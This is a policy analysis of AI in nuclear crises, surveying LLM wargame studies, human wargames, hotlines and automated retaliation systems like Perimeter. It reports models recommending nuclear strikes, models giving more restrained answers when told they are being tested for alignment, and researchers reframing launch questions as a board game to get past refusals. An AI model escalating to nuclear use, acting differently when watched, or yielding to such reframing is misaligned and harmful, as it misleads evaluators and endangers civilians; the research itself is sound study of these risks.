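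Chupilkin (2026), in *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, isolated the effect of knowing a game's maximum length. Two copies of a model repeatedly chose whether to attack or do nothing, and the game stopped as soon as either attacked. Every game was limited to ten rounds, but only some of the models knew this. War broke out in 65 percent of 80 games when the models did not know the limit, and in every game when they did. When models that did not know the limit could exchange messages, war broke out in 42.5 percent of games.

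Game theory also predicts this result, because Chupilkin made attacking a peaceful opponent the best outcome for the attacker. In the last round, a player has nothing left to lose by attacking. An opponent who expects that attack has reason to attack a round earlier, and so on back to the first round. In Schelling's game, peace was worth more than a successful surprise attack, so knowing which round was the last would not create this incentive.

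Neither experiment rushed the models' reasoning. With a deadline of 15 turns, GPT-5.2 had as much time to think on the fifteenth turn as on earlier ones, but it would lose its last chance to avoid defeat if it waited. A leader who expects to lose the country's missiles by waiting is in a similar position. The games are therefore weak evidence about hurried reasoning, but they suggest that an officer who tells a model "we must act now or lose" could get more aggressive advice than one who describes the same forces without a deadline.

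### Rules that rewarded escalation

Payne's scoring gave territory to whichever side took the more escalatory action, in proportion to the gap. A side that conceded therefore lost territory almost automatically, and civilian deaths did not count against the winner. Several scenarios also included warnings that backing down would bring disaster. A human player trying to win might have avoided concessions too. The models' refusal to concede is harder to explain by these incentives in games they were certain to lose, where they could have accepted a smaller defeat without penalty.

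The games also included random accidents. Whenever a model chose a nuclear-level action, including a threat, the game had a 5 to 15 percent chance of replacing it with an action up to three steps higher. Only the side that had the accident knew it was unintended. The LessWrong critique counts 46 accidents and objects that they could only escalate the conflict. Two of the three all-out nuclear wars resulted from accidents, after GPT-5.2 had chosen a final warning in one game and a limited set of strikes in the other. Gemini was the only model to choose all-out war deliberately. An accident could turn a decision to move tactical nuclear weapons forward into the use of one, so the rules may have increased the number of games with nuclear use.

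Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, argue that games between models show how models behave, not how people would. They suspect that the models escalate because they learned from texts that emphasize escalation. Classic works on nuclear strategy are mostly about threats and resolve, much less has been written about accepting defeat, and governments publicly exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons.

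The language a model reasons in can affect whether it launches a nuclear weapon in a simulated crisis. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 an English prompt about a country that was already winning and could destroy its rival with a nuclear weapon. The model launched in 93 percent of runs when told to reason in English and 37 percent when told to reason in Japanese. Touchent suggests that Japanese writing associates nuclear weapons more closely with their victims, but could not inspect the training data. Five of the nine models tested launched in most runs regardless of the language.

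### The same model as an adviser

Jensen and colleagues put models in a role closer to an adviser's. Experts wrote 76 crisis scenarios, and eight models chose one of five courses of action for a named nuclear-armed state: not escalating, threatening conventional force, using conventional force, threatening nuclear force, or using nuclear force. The models recommended threatening or using nuclear force in 8 to 23 percent of answers, depending on the model, but recommended using it in fewer than 2 percent.

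Touchent also cast the models as advisers, but in a far more permissive setting. The rival had no nuclear weapons and could not retaliate. According to the instructions, the leadership expected to win, and nothing mentioned civilians. Three studies tested GPT-5.2, and their results differed widely.

| Study | GPT-5.2's task | Nuclear use |
|---|---|---|
| Jensen and colleagues | Recommend one of five actions to a named state | Under 2% of answers |
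| Payne, no deadline | Lead a state for up to 40 turns | 17% of games |
| Payne, deadline | Lead a state for 12 to 20 turns | 100% of games |
| Touchent, in English | Advise a state whose rival cannot retaliate | 100% of answers |

The percentages are not directly comparable, because a model has many chances to use a weapon in a game but only one when it answers a question. Even so, the gap is too large to say that GPT-5.2 has a single tendency to recommend nuclear war. Dramatic language alone does not explain the gap. When Jensen and colleagues added sentences saying that the state's survival was at stake and that a nuclear strike was possible, GPT-5.2's rate of nuclear threats and strikes rose by only about 4 percentage points. The rules for winning, and whether the rival could retaliate, probably mattered more.

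A leader might also get different advice by asking the same model the same question twice. Jensen and colleagues asked each model every question five times, and all five answers agreed on only 43 percent of the crisis questions. On 24 percent, the same model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Suppose a model recommends a nuclear threat one time in five. If five officers each ask it the same question, the chance that at least one of them gets that recommendation is 67 percent, and the officers may pass on only the most alarming answer.

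The advice also varied by country. Models recommended nuclear threats or strikes in 31 percent of answers for North Korea and 10 percent for the United States. The difference may reflect states' nuclear policies rather than bias, since the models sometimes cited those policies, such as China's pledge not to use nuclear weapons first. But an officer who asked a model to predict a rival's next move could get a more alarming answer than the rival's own staff would get about the same situation.

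### Making the models less aggressive

Elbaum and Panter tested whether ordinary users could reduce escalation without retraining a model. They reran Rivera's peaceful starting scenario ten times for each change, using Mistral-7B, a small model with little safety training. The unmodified model's escalation score averaged 6.37.

| Change | Average score | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| 50 words summarising research on escalation | Not given | 8% |
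| Ask the model to weigh its aims against the risk of an unwanted response | 4.61 | 28% |
| Lower the temperature from 1 to 0.5 | 3.96 | 38% |
| Lower the temperature to 0.01 | 3.33 | 48% |
| Ask the model to think about how to de-escalate | 2.76 | 57% |

Temperature controls how much randomness goes into a model's choice of words. Lowering it makes likely answers even likelier, so it would make attacks rarer in a model that seldom attacks but more frequent in one that usually does. In a simplified case with two possible answers, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 would reduce a 10 percent attack rate to about 1 percent but raise a 60 percent rate to 69 percent. At 0.01, the model that started at 60 percent would almost always attack.

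Some models may recommend nuclear use only because their answers vary, while others may do so more consistently. In the benchmark by Jensen and colleagues, 78 percent of DeepSeek's nuclear recommendations came on questions where it also gave non-nuclear answers, so a lower temperature, which makes answers less random, might reduce them. Gemini was the most consistent model on crisis questions and also recommended nuclear use most often, though in only 1.9 percent of answers.

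The prompt that asked for de-escalation eliminated nuclear strikes, which had occurred about six times across the ten original simulations. Such a prompt is an easy and sensible precaution, but the result mainly shows that the model follows instructions, and a user who wanted a tougher plan could ask for one. Elbaum and Panter did not measure whether the countries achieved their goals, so some of the restraint could have involved giving in to an attacker. They conclude that calls to restrict these models in national security are premature, but one small model in one scenario is not enough to support that, especially as the average escalation score still rose over the 14 days.

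### Would a real crisis produce the same advice?

A model may treat an invented crisis as fiction. Touchent presented the decision as a board game because several models, particularly Claude Sonnet, refused to answer when asked directly whether to launch. A real officer who met such a refusal could similarly reword the question, perhaps by calling it an exercise, and get a recommendation.

Models may also give more restrained answers when told they are being tested. Chupilkin (2026), in *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, asked 20 models to rate from 0 to 100 how willing they were to start a war. The average was 20.7. Adding one sentence, "You are tested for alignment with human values", lowered it to 7.3, and every model's average fell. Without the sentence, the chance of winning had the largest effect on the answers of 17 models, but with it, civilian casualties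 had the largest effect for 12. A military user would have no reason to include such a sentence, so a safety test with an obvious purpose could overstate how restrained a model would be in use.

The answers a model can choose from also affect what it recommends. When Jensen and colleagues let models reject all the listed options in a sample of crisis questions, the models did so 19 percent of the time, often proposing a combination such as diplomacy backed by pressure. In *The Foreign Policy AI Evaluation Gap*, Pozniak and Sania (2026) argue that multiple-choice tests can be useful for narrow tasks but mislead when people treat them as tests of overall diplomatic judgment. They screened 79,954 papers and found only 12 that evaluated AI for foreign policy.

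Models change faster than the research on them. Payne published in February 2026, and by September Chupilkin was testing GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5. The later studies set different tasks, so they cannot show whether a newer model would change under a deadline as GPT-5.2 did. A government would need to test the version it used, with its own instructions and data, and retest it after each update.

Payne's models also needed no one's approval, because they played heads of state whose choices took effect at once. When a model is only an adviser, people can question its recommendation, ask for alternatives or ignore it, and people in experiments often reject a machine's advice. A nuclear launch on a model's recommendation is therefore much less likely than the games imply. A leader can more easily accept a recommendation to make a nuclear threat, because a threat seems to stop short of war, and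 the models in the benchmark recommended threats far more often than nuclear use.

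## How AI affects signals between rivals

A threat or an offer to stop works only if the rival notices it and understands it as the leader intended. In a crisis, leaders send many of these messages through actions, such as moving ships or recalling bombers, because a rival has good reason to doubt words alone. AI can change who performs these actions, who interprets them and how much time passes between them.

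### How a crisis signal works

A crisis signal has four steps: one state acts, and its rival notices, infers resolve or restraint, and answers before the first state moves again. Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* stresses the rival's inference, because a deterrent threat depends on how the rival perceives it.

People make mistakes at these steps even without AI. In a U.S. Department of Defense simulation of a war with China, the Chinese side moved its DF-31 nuclear missiles out of their garrisons to keep them safe. The American side mistook this for a show of resolve and responded by sending its missile submarines out of port. When the Chinese side later deployed missile submarines to the Bohai Sea to show resolve, the Americans received no intelligence about them. Better surveillance software might have found the submarines,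 but it could not have shown why the missiles had moved.

### Where AI can break the exchange

The first danger is that a rival can act faster than a government can reply. Suppose a government needs three hours to notice a move, interpret it, choose an answer and deliver it. If its rival moves every six hours, each answer arrives in time to affect the next move. If software lets the rival move every 40 minutes, the rival will have made four more moves before the first answer arrives. An offer to stop, sent in reply to the first move, could then look like a reaction to the fifth, and in a flash war no answer would arrive in time.

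Software might also mistake a move meant as a warning for an attack. Extra reconnaissance flights, for example, may be meant to show that a state is watching, but they also help it choose targets. *Algorithmic Stability*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, considers this error unlikely because wars are rare and extra reconnaissance is common, so software that has learned from past cases should treat more flights as routine. This argument is reasonable for software trained on real events, but less so for a warning model trained mostly on simulated attacks. Software that treats the flights as routine may also fail to pass on the warning they were meant to send.

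Finally, the rival may not be able to tell whether a human chose the act. Suppose a leader is equally likely to be resolute or irresolute. A resolute leader would send drones close to the rival's ships 60 percent of the time, and an irresolute one 10 percent. If the drones come close, the chance that the leader is resolute rises from 50 to 86 percent. Now suppose there is a 30 percent chance that the drones' software would bring them close whatever the leader wanted. Seeing the drones come close then raises the chance that the leader is resolute only to 66 percent. An irresolute leader would also find it harder to show restraint, because the drones would come close 37 percent of the time instead of 10.

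In September 2026, American and Chinese security experts warned that an AI system might interfere with a nuclear command network or launch a military cyber operation, according to AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026). Washington or Beijing could then have minutes to decide whether the other government had attacked.

### The CSIS wargame

In early 2023, CSIS ran a game to test whether knowing about a rival's AI changes how people handle a crisis. The 29 players each had at least ten years of national security experience. They played Green State, which has a treaty with a small country, Orange State. Their rival, Purple State, disputes Orange State's maritime territory. Green and Purple both have nuclear weapons and a second-strike capability.

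CSIS randomly divided the players into two groups in separate rooms. Both received the same briefing except for the intelligence estimate of Purple's AI. One group knew how extensively Purple used AI and that the two sides were about equal. The other knew that Purple had AI but not how much Purple used it to make decisions. Purple followed a script and escalated no matter what the players did.

In the first round, a crisis without fighting, each player chose three of 24 possible responses, divided equally among diplomatic, informational, military and economic measures. In the second round, Purple fired cruise missiles at an airfield and a naval base in Orange State, killing as many as 20 Orange personnel and four Green advisers. Players chose a military response and decided which part of Purple's military network it should affect: the sensors, communications, data processing, decision-making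 or weapons. In the third round, Purple used conventional weapons against Green's intelligence satellites, early-warning radars and bomber bases, and threatened to use nuclear weapons if Green struck again.

| What CSIS compared | Rival's AI known | Rival's AI unknown | Significant difference? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mix of measures, round 1 | Over 60% of players combined several kinds | Over 60% | No |
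| Severity of measures, round 1 | More of the mildest measures | More mid-level measures | No |
| Part of the network to target | Decision-making and processing | Weapons | No |
| Perceived nuclear risk, rounds 2 and 3 | Rose in round 3 | Rose in round 3 | No |
| Conventional response, round 3 | Limited strikes | More aggressive strikes | Yes |

Knowing about their rival Purple's AI made no significant difference to players' overall strategy or to how likely they thought nuclear escalation was, but it did affect how hard they hit back once a large conventional war had begun. Players who did not know the extent of Purple's AI argued for "escalating to de-escalate", using a stronger strike to make up for what they did not know. Players who knew chose limited strikes, partly because they thought they were signalling to Purple's software as well as its leaders and wanted to leave a way out.

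The same pattern appeared faintly in the first round. The group that knew about Purple's AI chose the mildest kind of measure ten times, compared with four times in the other group, because its members expected Purple's network to pick up weak signals. In the group that did not know, 60 percent of choices were at the third of six severity levels, compared with 36 percent in the group that knew. The players who did not know were testing how Purple would react. Both groups also looked for ways to calm the crisis, and some players were willing to slow their own operations to give diplomacy time.

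### Slowing a rival or blinding it

Some players who knew about Purple's AI wanted to attack its decision-making systems. They hoped this would make it harder for Purple to retaliate at machine speed and slow the crisis enough for people to take part in it. They discussed feeding false data to the software that helped Purple's leaders understand events. But they worried that Purple might see a strike on large data centres as an attack on its civilians, because these centres often share sites with energy and telecommunications equipment.

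Other players worried about cutting Purple's communications. Software that stops receiving new data may keep giving advice based on old data, which could make a poor system worse. If Green pulled its ships back after such an attack, Purple's software might still show them advancing. CSIS adds that blinding a nuclear-armed rival could trigger an automatic retaliation system, if the rival had one.

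The same attack could therefore slow one rival down and panic another, depending on how each rival's leaders responded when their screens went blank or stopped making sense. Leaders with a practised manual procedure might wait, while leaders who already feared a first strike could take the attack as the start of one. Deceiving a rival's software also makes negotiation harder, because the rival needs accurate information to recognise an offer to stop.

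Players who did not know how Purple used AI mostly preferred to hit its weapons. They thought a physical strike would be quick and visible, and that they could keep it proportionate. Such a strike has an advantage over a secret cyberattack as a signal, because the rival can see what happened and who did it. But it kills people, which makes the next step harder to control.

### How much 29 players can show

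With only about 14 or 15 players in each group, the study could easily have missed a real effect. If, for example, 30 percent of players would choose a severe response when they knew about the rival's AI and 60 percent when they did not, a comparison this small would miss that difference more often than not. The lack of a significant difference in strategy or perceived nuclear risk is therefore weak evidence that no difference exists, and too weak to support CSIS's conclusion that AI is as likely to stabilise a crisis as to destabilise it.

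There is also reason to be cautious about the one significant result. CSIS reported six main comparisons between the groups. If knowledge of the rival's AI had no effect and the comparisons were independent, the chance of at least one looking significant at the usual 5 percent level would still be about one in four. The players also talked with others in the same room, so one persuasive person could have swayed several answers.

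The scripted opponent, Purple, allowed CSIS to give every player the same provocation. However, Purple escalated whether Green threatened, negotiated or withdrew, so the game shows which signals experienced people send but not whether those signals work. Players encountered Purple's AI only as a paragraph in an intelligence estimate. No software misclassified a move or acted before a player could reply, and no group faced a rival without AI. CSIS recommends more players, including more from outside the United States, and more levels of AI capability.

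### RAND's game with autonomous forces

*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (RAND, 2020) puts autonomous forces into the fighting. In its future scenario, China is the strongest power in East Asia, the United States, Japan and South Korea are trying to balance against it, and all four have AI and autonomous weapons. Yuna Wong, the report's lead author, describes the question in RAND's *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020) as whether decisions made at machine speed could also lead to escalation at machine speed.

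The Sasakawa Peace Foundation, a Japanese organisation, gives a detailed account of the moves.

| Move | Response |
|---|---|
| The United States cuts a Chinese aircraft carrier off from China's central AI decision-support system | Little effect, because the carrier is not very modern |
| The United States and Japan hold exercises near the disputed Senkaku Islands with their ships' missile defences fully autonomous | China only watches |
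| China's AI sends one destroyer to blockade one Japanese port | The Americans see no point in it, and the blockade fails |
| China begins unrestricted submarine warfare and sinks an uncrewed Japanese cargo ship | The United States and Japan send anti-submarine forces |
| China shoots down uncrewed anti-submarine aircraft | The United States and Japan sink a crewed Chinese submarine, causing the first deaths |
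| China fires missiles at the American and Japanese fleets | The fleets withdraw with damage and casualties, and China declares victory |

The game ended there, but the American side said it would have considered attacking China's carriers next. Wong recalled that the first human deaths "really raised the temperature".

The two sides combined people and machines in opposite ways. The United States and Japan mostly left decisions to humans and put machines where attacks were likely to fall. RAND considered this mix less dangerous because people can intervene and losing a machine creates less pressure for revenge. China left many decisions to AI but still had crews on its ships and submarines. RAND considered this more dangerous because a machine could make a mistake that kills people. But the safer mix left the United States and Japan mostly reacting while China kept the initiative, so a government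 that feared losing might copy China's approach.

RAND concluded that the speed of autonomous systems led to inadvertent escalation in its wargame, but the sequence of moves gives clearer evidence of misunderstanding than of speed. The Americans could not work out what the one-ship blockade meant, and China may have thought that sinking uncrewed ships and aircraft carried little risk. The first deaths followed a decision by the side that relied mainly on human judgment. Speed could also have contributed, but a summary of the game does not separate its effects from those of misunderstanding.

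RAND also expected machines to be worse than people at understanding deterrence signals, especially signals of de-escalation. An attack usually leaves wreckage that a sensor can detect, but restraint is often the absence of an action, such as when a ship's crew could have fired and didn't. Recognising restraint requires knowing what the other side could have done and why it chose not to. Software could be programmed to look for particular signs of restraint, but a rival might then imitate those signs to gain time.

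The game suggested that crewed forces may deter better than uncrewed ones, presumably because risking lives shows more commitment. But replacing crewed forces with uncrewed ones did not necessarily make a promise to an ally look weaker. To show resolve, players also changed how much autonomy their weapons had, although the Chinese side simply watched when the missile defences near the Senkakus became fully autonomous. Such a signal has little effect if the rival cannot see how autonomous the weapons are or does not care.

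RAND describes its study as exploratory. Neither China nor the United States had large autonomous forces deployed for war in 2020, so the machines' behaviour in the game must have depended heavily on people's assumptions about them. CSIS criticises the wider literature for relying on illustrative games that cannot test claims about escalation. Its own game had a control and random assignment, but left out the autonomous weapons that caused most of the problems in RAND's game. The two results are compatible, because leaders may plan much the same strategy whatever they know about a rival's AI and still lose control once machines begin sinking ships.

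### Hotlines that nobody answers

A hotline lets a government explain an act before its rival has to guess the reason for it. Washington and Moscow agreed to set one up in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis had shown how slow ordinary diplomacy was. In *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline*, Ruhl (2024) recounts that the Soviet embassy in Washington had relied on a telegraph messenger. The ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, later recalled hoping that the messenger would not stop on the way to chat with a girl. The two countries went on to use the hotline dozens of times.

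The United States and China have had a direct phone line between their leaders since 1998 and one between their defence officials since 2008, but China often does not answer. *Seatbelts for Speeders* (Freeman and McFarland, 2026) lists several examples. Jiang Zemin refused Bill Clinton's call for days after American bombs hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999. After an American and a Chinese military aircraft collided in 2001, China's foreign ministry took 12 hours to respond to the US ambassador. In 2023, China's defence minister refused a call after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon.

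Freeman and McFarland attribute this partly to how China's government works. Lower officials don't dare speak to Americans until the top leadership has settled on a position, which can take days. Chinese leaders also see such channels as seat belts for a speeding driver, because they might make the United States feel safer operating near China. And Chinese strategists see crises as a chance to gain leverage, which they could lose by explaining themselves quickly.

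The defence line has had one clear success. In autumn 2020, American officials learned that China's military feared an attack before the US election. General Mark Milley, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, used the line to tell his Chinese counterpart that none was coming. Freeman and McFarland think China took the call because it believed an attack might be close. If so, China might also answer after a frightening AI accident, but a 12-hour delay would be far too long if autonomous forces were still exchanging fire.

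Ruhl proposed a hotline for AI incidents in 2024, and in September 2026 the US and China agreed to create a channel for them. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements. The two governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). Relations between the two militaries may have made agreement easier. In July a Pentagon official, Alvaro Smith, said their communication was "stronger than it has been in years", Stars and Stripes (2026) reported.

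The agreement is useful, but the record gives little reason to expect quick answers. A text line could help, and Ruhl has suggested one that lets an official confirm receiving a message without replying to it. A junior Chinese officer might be able to do that without waiting for the leadership, and Washington would at least know that its explanation had arrived. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, argue that the two governments first need a habit of talking. That habit would also give officials on each side some idea of how the other normally responds.

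### Notices, incident rules and pauses

Ruhl also suggests that the two countries warn each other before deploying new AI-enabled military systems, much as the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1971 to give notice of some missile launches. A government that expects autonomous boats in an area is less likely to mistake them for the start of an attack. The notice could also include a contact to call if a boat behaves strangely.

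Rivals cannot easily check whether a notice is true. According to *Autonomy and International Stability* (2024), from the Center for a New American Security, a rival can see where a drone is, how it moves, its lights and markings, and sometimes its weapons, but cannot readily tell whether it is autonomous or remotely controlled, or what it will do if another craft comes too close. The paper therefore recommends agreements about visible behaviour. A rule that drones must keep a certain distance from crewed ships is easier to verify than a promise to keep a human in charge of them.

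Claims that an incident was an accident have the same problem. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* points out that an accident is hard to prove when software is involved, and a state that had deliberately tested its rival's defences could also blame a fault. If a drone was involved, the state could make its claim more convincing by recalling its other drones of the same type, because doing so would weaken a state that was lying.

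An incidents agreement would set out such steps in advance. The model is the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement, which gave American and Soviet ships rules for meeting one another. CNAS finds that it reduced the number and severity of collisions and near-collisions, but Soviet warships still deliberately bumped American ones in the 1980s. Existing rules are also poorly suited to uncrewed vessels. Breaking Defense notes that some require lookouts at all hours, which a ship without a crew cannot provide. CNAS proposes amending these rules, giving uncrewed craft radio frequencies for contacting crewed ones, and having both sides agree not to blind each other's navigation and collision-avoidance sensors.

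The CNAS proposal would let either side suspend most of the rules at any time. That makes agreement easier but leaves little protection in a severe crisis, when CNAS expects states might set the rules aside. Suspending the rules openly would at least signal this to the rival, but breaking them in secret could be worse than having no rules, because the rival might treat the violation as a reason to escalate.

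A pause would deal with speed more directly. Two states could agree in advance that after an autonomous system causes a death, both will keep their uncrewed forces outside a certain area for six hours. In the earlier example, a government that needs three hours to reply would have time to answer once and receive a response. The CSIS players were willing to slow their own operations, which suggests that experienced officials might find such a pause appealing.

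But each side would want to know that the other had stopped too. Ships and larger aircraft are fairly easy to watch, while a cyber operation could continue unseen. A pause would also favour whichever side had just gained ground or needed time to bring up reinforcements. It would be most practical for a small area and a short period, when neither side could gain much by cheating.

### Attacks on the channel itself

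All of these measures rely on messages reaching the other side. Cimbala warns in *Nuclear Crisis Management and Deterrence* (INSS, 2018) that cyberwar could disrupt communication between governments in a crisis or confuse their assessments of what is happening. The Washington Times (2020) reported fears among American officials and specialists that new crisis lines with China could be used for attack or deception.

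A broken line is especially dangerous if the rival often ignores calls. Suppose there is a 5 percent chance that an intruder has cut the line. If the rival normally answers 95 percent of calls, an unanswered call raises that chance to 51 percent, and the caller has good reason to try another route. If the rival normally answers 20 percent, the chance rises only to about 6 percent, so the caller will probably assume the rival is refusing to talk and may take the silence as hostile.

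Automatic receipts and regular test messages would help each side tell whether the other was refusing to reply or the line had a technical fault. A second line over different equipment would make both harder to block. False messages, including imitated voices, need a different defence. Digital signatures have the same strengths and limits here as for warning data, though a text message gives staff time to check the signature before anyone reacts. For a message that could start or stop a war, each side would also need to know someone on the other side whom it could reach separately.

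## Why states might delegate or automate retaliation

Leaders need their orders to reach their own forces even more than they need a rival to understand their messages. If a hotline fails, they can try another line, but if they cannot reach their missile forces, they cannot retaliate. Governments that fear this have looked for ways to retaliate without a last-minute order from the top. These arrangements can also make it easier to start a nuclear war by mistake.

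### The always/never dilemma

States want every valid launch order to be carried out and no launch to happen without one. Strategists call the conflict between these goals the always/never dilemma. It arises even in deciding how many people a launch should require.

Suppose two officers, acting independently, control a missile. Each has a 98 percent chance of carrying out a valid order and a 1 in 10,000 chance of trying to fire without one. If firing requires both officers, a valid order works 96 percent of the time and the chance of an unauthorised launch is 1 in 100 million. If either officer can fire alone, a valid order works 99.96 percent of the time, but the chance of an unauthorised launch rises to about 1 in 5,000.

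A government can put safety first in peacetime, because an attack is unlikely. In a crisis it worries more that its orders will not get through, and its response depends on what it expects to lose.

| What the government fears losing | Response | How this protects retaliation | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to use its missiles | Launch on warning | The missiles leave before the attack lands | The leader launches on a false alarm |
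| Its leaders, or its links to them | Predelegation | Commanders can fire without a new order | A commander misreads events or fires without good reason |
| Leaders, links and time together | Automation | A machine passes on the authority to fire, or fires | A fault or an intruder starts a war that nobody chose |

Under launch on warning, the national leader still decides whether to launch and can doubt the alarm. Predelegation gives that decision to officers who may know much less about the crisis. Under full automation, there may be nobody to question whether the evidence makes sense.

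Michael Horowitz, a political scientist and former Pentagon official, argues in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* that AI in conventional war could push states towards launch on warning and predelegation. Leaders may fear losing a very fast war before they have time to make a reasoned nuclear decision. But he notes that nuclear planners often assume a conventional war is already going badly, so they already allow for stress and short deadlines.

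A hypothetical example shows when predelegation might be worth the danger. Suppose a rival has a 3 percent chance of attacking during a crisis, hoping to kill the government's leaders before they can order retaliation. Giving ten commanders advance authority to retaliate would cut that chance to 1 percent. But each commander has a 0.1 percent chance of firing by mistake, which together adds about 1 percent. The total chance of nuclear war would fall from 3 percent to about 2 percent.

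If the rival already expected retaliation and had only a 0.5 percent chance of attacking, predelegation could reduce the risk by at most half a percentage point, while the commanders would add a full point. Predelegation would also do harm if the government kept it secret, because the rival would still have a 3 percent chance of attacking and the commanders would raise the total risk to about 4 percent. The wargame team that predelegated authority was therefore right to plan on telling its rival.

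### The Soviet Perimeter system

During the Cold War, the Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter, or Dead Hand, to make sure it could retaliate even if an American attack killed its leaders. According to Schwartz and Horowitz's *Delegating Destruction* (2026), once someone switched the system on, it monitored radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors for a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory. If it detected one, it checked whether it still had a communications link to the leadership. If the link was down, it transferred launch authority to a lower-level official in a protected bunker, on the assumption that the leaders had been killed.

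Horowitz notes that experts disagree about how Perimeter worked and whether the Soviet Union ever fully deployed it. In most of the accounts he draws on, the system would try to contact the General Staff. If nobody answered, it would give local commanders authority to launch and fire rockets that broadcast the launch order.

These descriptions differ in how much they leave to people. An official alone in a bunker could refuse to act, much as Petrov refused to believe the warning on his screens. Missile crews who received a launch order by rocket would have little reason to question it, and it is unclear whether a person had to approve firing those rockets. The American system also transmitted launch orders automatically, but only after a person had started it.

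In one respect Perimeter was safer than launch on warning. It waited for signs of an actual nuclear explosion, so Petrov's false alarm would not have set it off. A Soviet leader who trusted it to retaliate if an attack proved real could also have decided not to launch on a doubtful warning.

The Soviet Perimeter system could have given an official in a bunker the authority to start a nuclear war even without an American attack. A single bomb in Moscow, set off by accident or by terrorists, could have met the system's conditions by producing both an explosion and silence from the leadership. The official would have had no way of knowing who was responsible. Moscow also kept Perimeter secret during the Cold War, so it may have reassured Soviet leaders but could hardly have deterred American ones.

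### The case for an American version

In 2019 Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin argued in War on the Rocks that the United States needed its own "dead hand," an automated system with responses chosen in advance. They wrote that hypersonic missiles, stealthy nuclear-armed cruise missiles and underwater nuclear drones were shortening the time available to respond, and that an attack might cripple the command system before the president could act. The system would make retaliation more certain, so a rival would gain less by trying to kill the president.

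According to Schwartz and Horowitz, nearly all scholars, including those who see other benefits in nuclear automation, see substantial risk in removing people from decisions about nuclear use. One reason is that software can fail in ways its makers did not expect. Schwartz and Horowitz cite the Boeing 737 MAX, whose automated flight-control software caused fatal crashes in 2018 and 2019. Boeing could correct the software after those crashes, but a state might not get the chance to correct a nuclear launch system after it failed.

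The proposal's central argument about speed also has a problem. To fire before fast-moving weapons landed, the system would have to act on satellite and radar warnings, which would make it much more vulnerable to false alarms than Perimeter was. If it waited for explosions instead, speed would matter less, because American submarines could still retaliate after an attack. The remaining danger would be that no one with authority could reach the submarines. Extra communication links and a well-protected successor to the president would reduce that danger without giving the decision to a machine.

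Militaries also tend to resist automation. Horowitz argues that armed forces want full control over weapons of mass destruction and that leaders dislike limiting their own options. In 2016, General Robin Rand, who oversaw the US Air Force's nuclear bombers and missiles, said he wanted a crew aboard the B-21 bomber, then in development, partly because it would carry nuclear weapons.

### Automation as a threat

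Lowther and McGiffin wanted automation to deter a nuclear attack, but a state could also use it to support aggression. Nuclear threats have a poor record for this purpose. In 1999 Pakistan sent troops into Indian-controlled Kashmir, hoping its nuclear arsenal would make India accept the incursion, but India fought back. A state that fires nuclear weapons at a rival able to retaliate invites its own destruction, so the rival may not believe the threat.

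Schwartz and Horowitz compare such a crisis to a game of chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the one who swerves loses. A driver who visibly throws the steering wheel out of the car can no longer swerve, so the other driver has to. Public threats, high alert levels and predelegation all make it harder to back down, but a person still has to choose to fire. A computer with no instructions to weigh the consequences will carry out the threat however disastrous that would be.

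In an invented example, a state facing a nuclear threat loses 30 if it backs down, 100 if it defies the threat and its rival carries it out, and nothing if it defies the threat and the rival does not. If the rival's human leader has a 20 percent chance of carrying out the threat, defiance has an expected loss of 20, so the state defies it. If the rival hands the decision to a machine that has an 80 percent chance of firing, defiance has an expected loss of 80, so the state backs down.

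If the machine also has a 5 percent chance of firing by mistake after the state has backed down, the expected loss from backing down is 33.5, still far less than 80. The rival gets its way, but both sides run a 1 in 20 risk of accidental nuclear war.

The threat works only if backing down makes the target much safer. If a faulty machine had a 75 percent chance of firing even if the target backed down, backing down would have an expected loss of 82.5, and the target would do better to defy the threat.

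### The Estonia experiments

Schwartz and Horowitz tested the idea on members of the British public and Parliament. Their scenario is set in 2030, after the war in Ukraine has ended. Russia, still led by Vladimir Putin, invades Estonia, a NATO member. Putin threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon at targets in the United Kingdom and other European countries at the first sign that NATO is using missiles or strike aircraft against Russian forces in Estonia.

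In one version, Putin keeps control of the decision. In the other, he announces that Russia's AI will launch automatically if its early-warning systems detect a NATO missile launch or the deployment of strike aircraft. British and American intelligence agencies confirm in both versions that Putin has given the order, and in the automated version also that the system is on. Participants then estimated how likely Russia was to use a nuclear weapon if NATO intervened, and said whether they would support British participation.

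The first study, in September 2023, had 800 participants from the public. The second, in February 2024, had about 1,060 and dropped the sentences stating outright whether Putin or a computer would make the final decision. In both studies, each participant read only one version of the threat. The third, in October 2024, surveyed 117 members of Parliament (MPs), who read both versions in random order.

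| Effect of automating the threat | Public, first study | Public, second study | MPs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected chance that Russia would carry it out | 12.3 points higher | Higher | No difference (about 39% for both) |
| Willingness to back down | Greater | No significant difference | Support for intervening 9 points lower |
| Expected chance of a launch by mistake | Over 13 points higher | Higher | No significant difference |

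In the first study, 20 percent of people strongly opposed intervening against the automated threat, compared with 10.9 percent for the non-automated one. But between 42 and 47 percent still supported intervention, depending on the version. Automation didn't significantly increase support for military spending or opposition to nuclear disarmament, so Russia would not have faced the political consequences that Schwartz and Horowitz expected.

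The results support the idea that automation can strengthen a threat, but they do not consistently support the theory's explanation, which is that people back down because they find the threat more believable. MPs were more likely to back down when the threat was automated, but they did not find it more believable. People in the second study did find it more believable, but they were not clearly more willing to back down. The 9-percentage-point difference among MPs also represents only about ten people.

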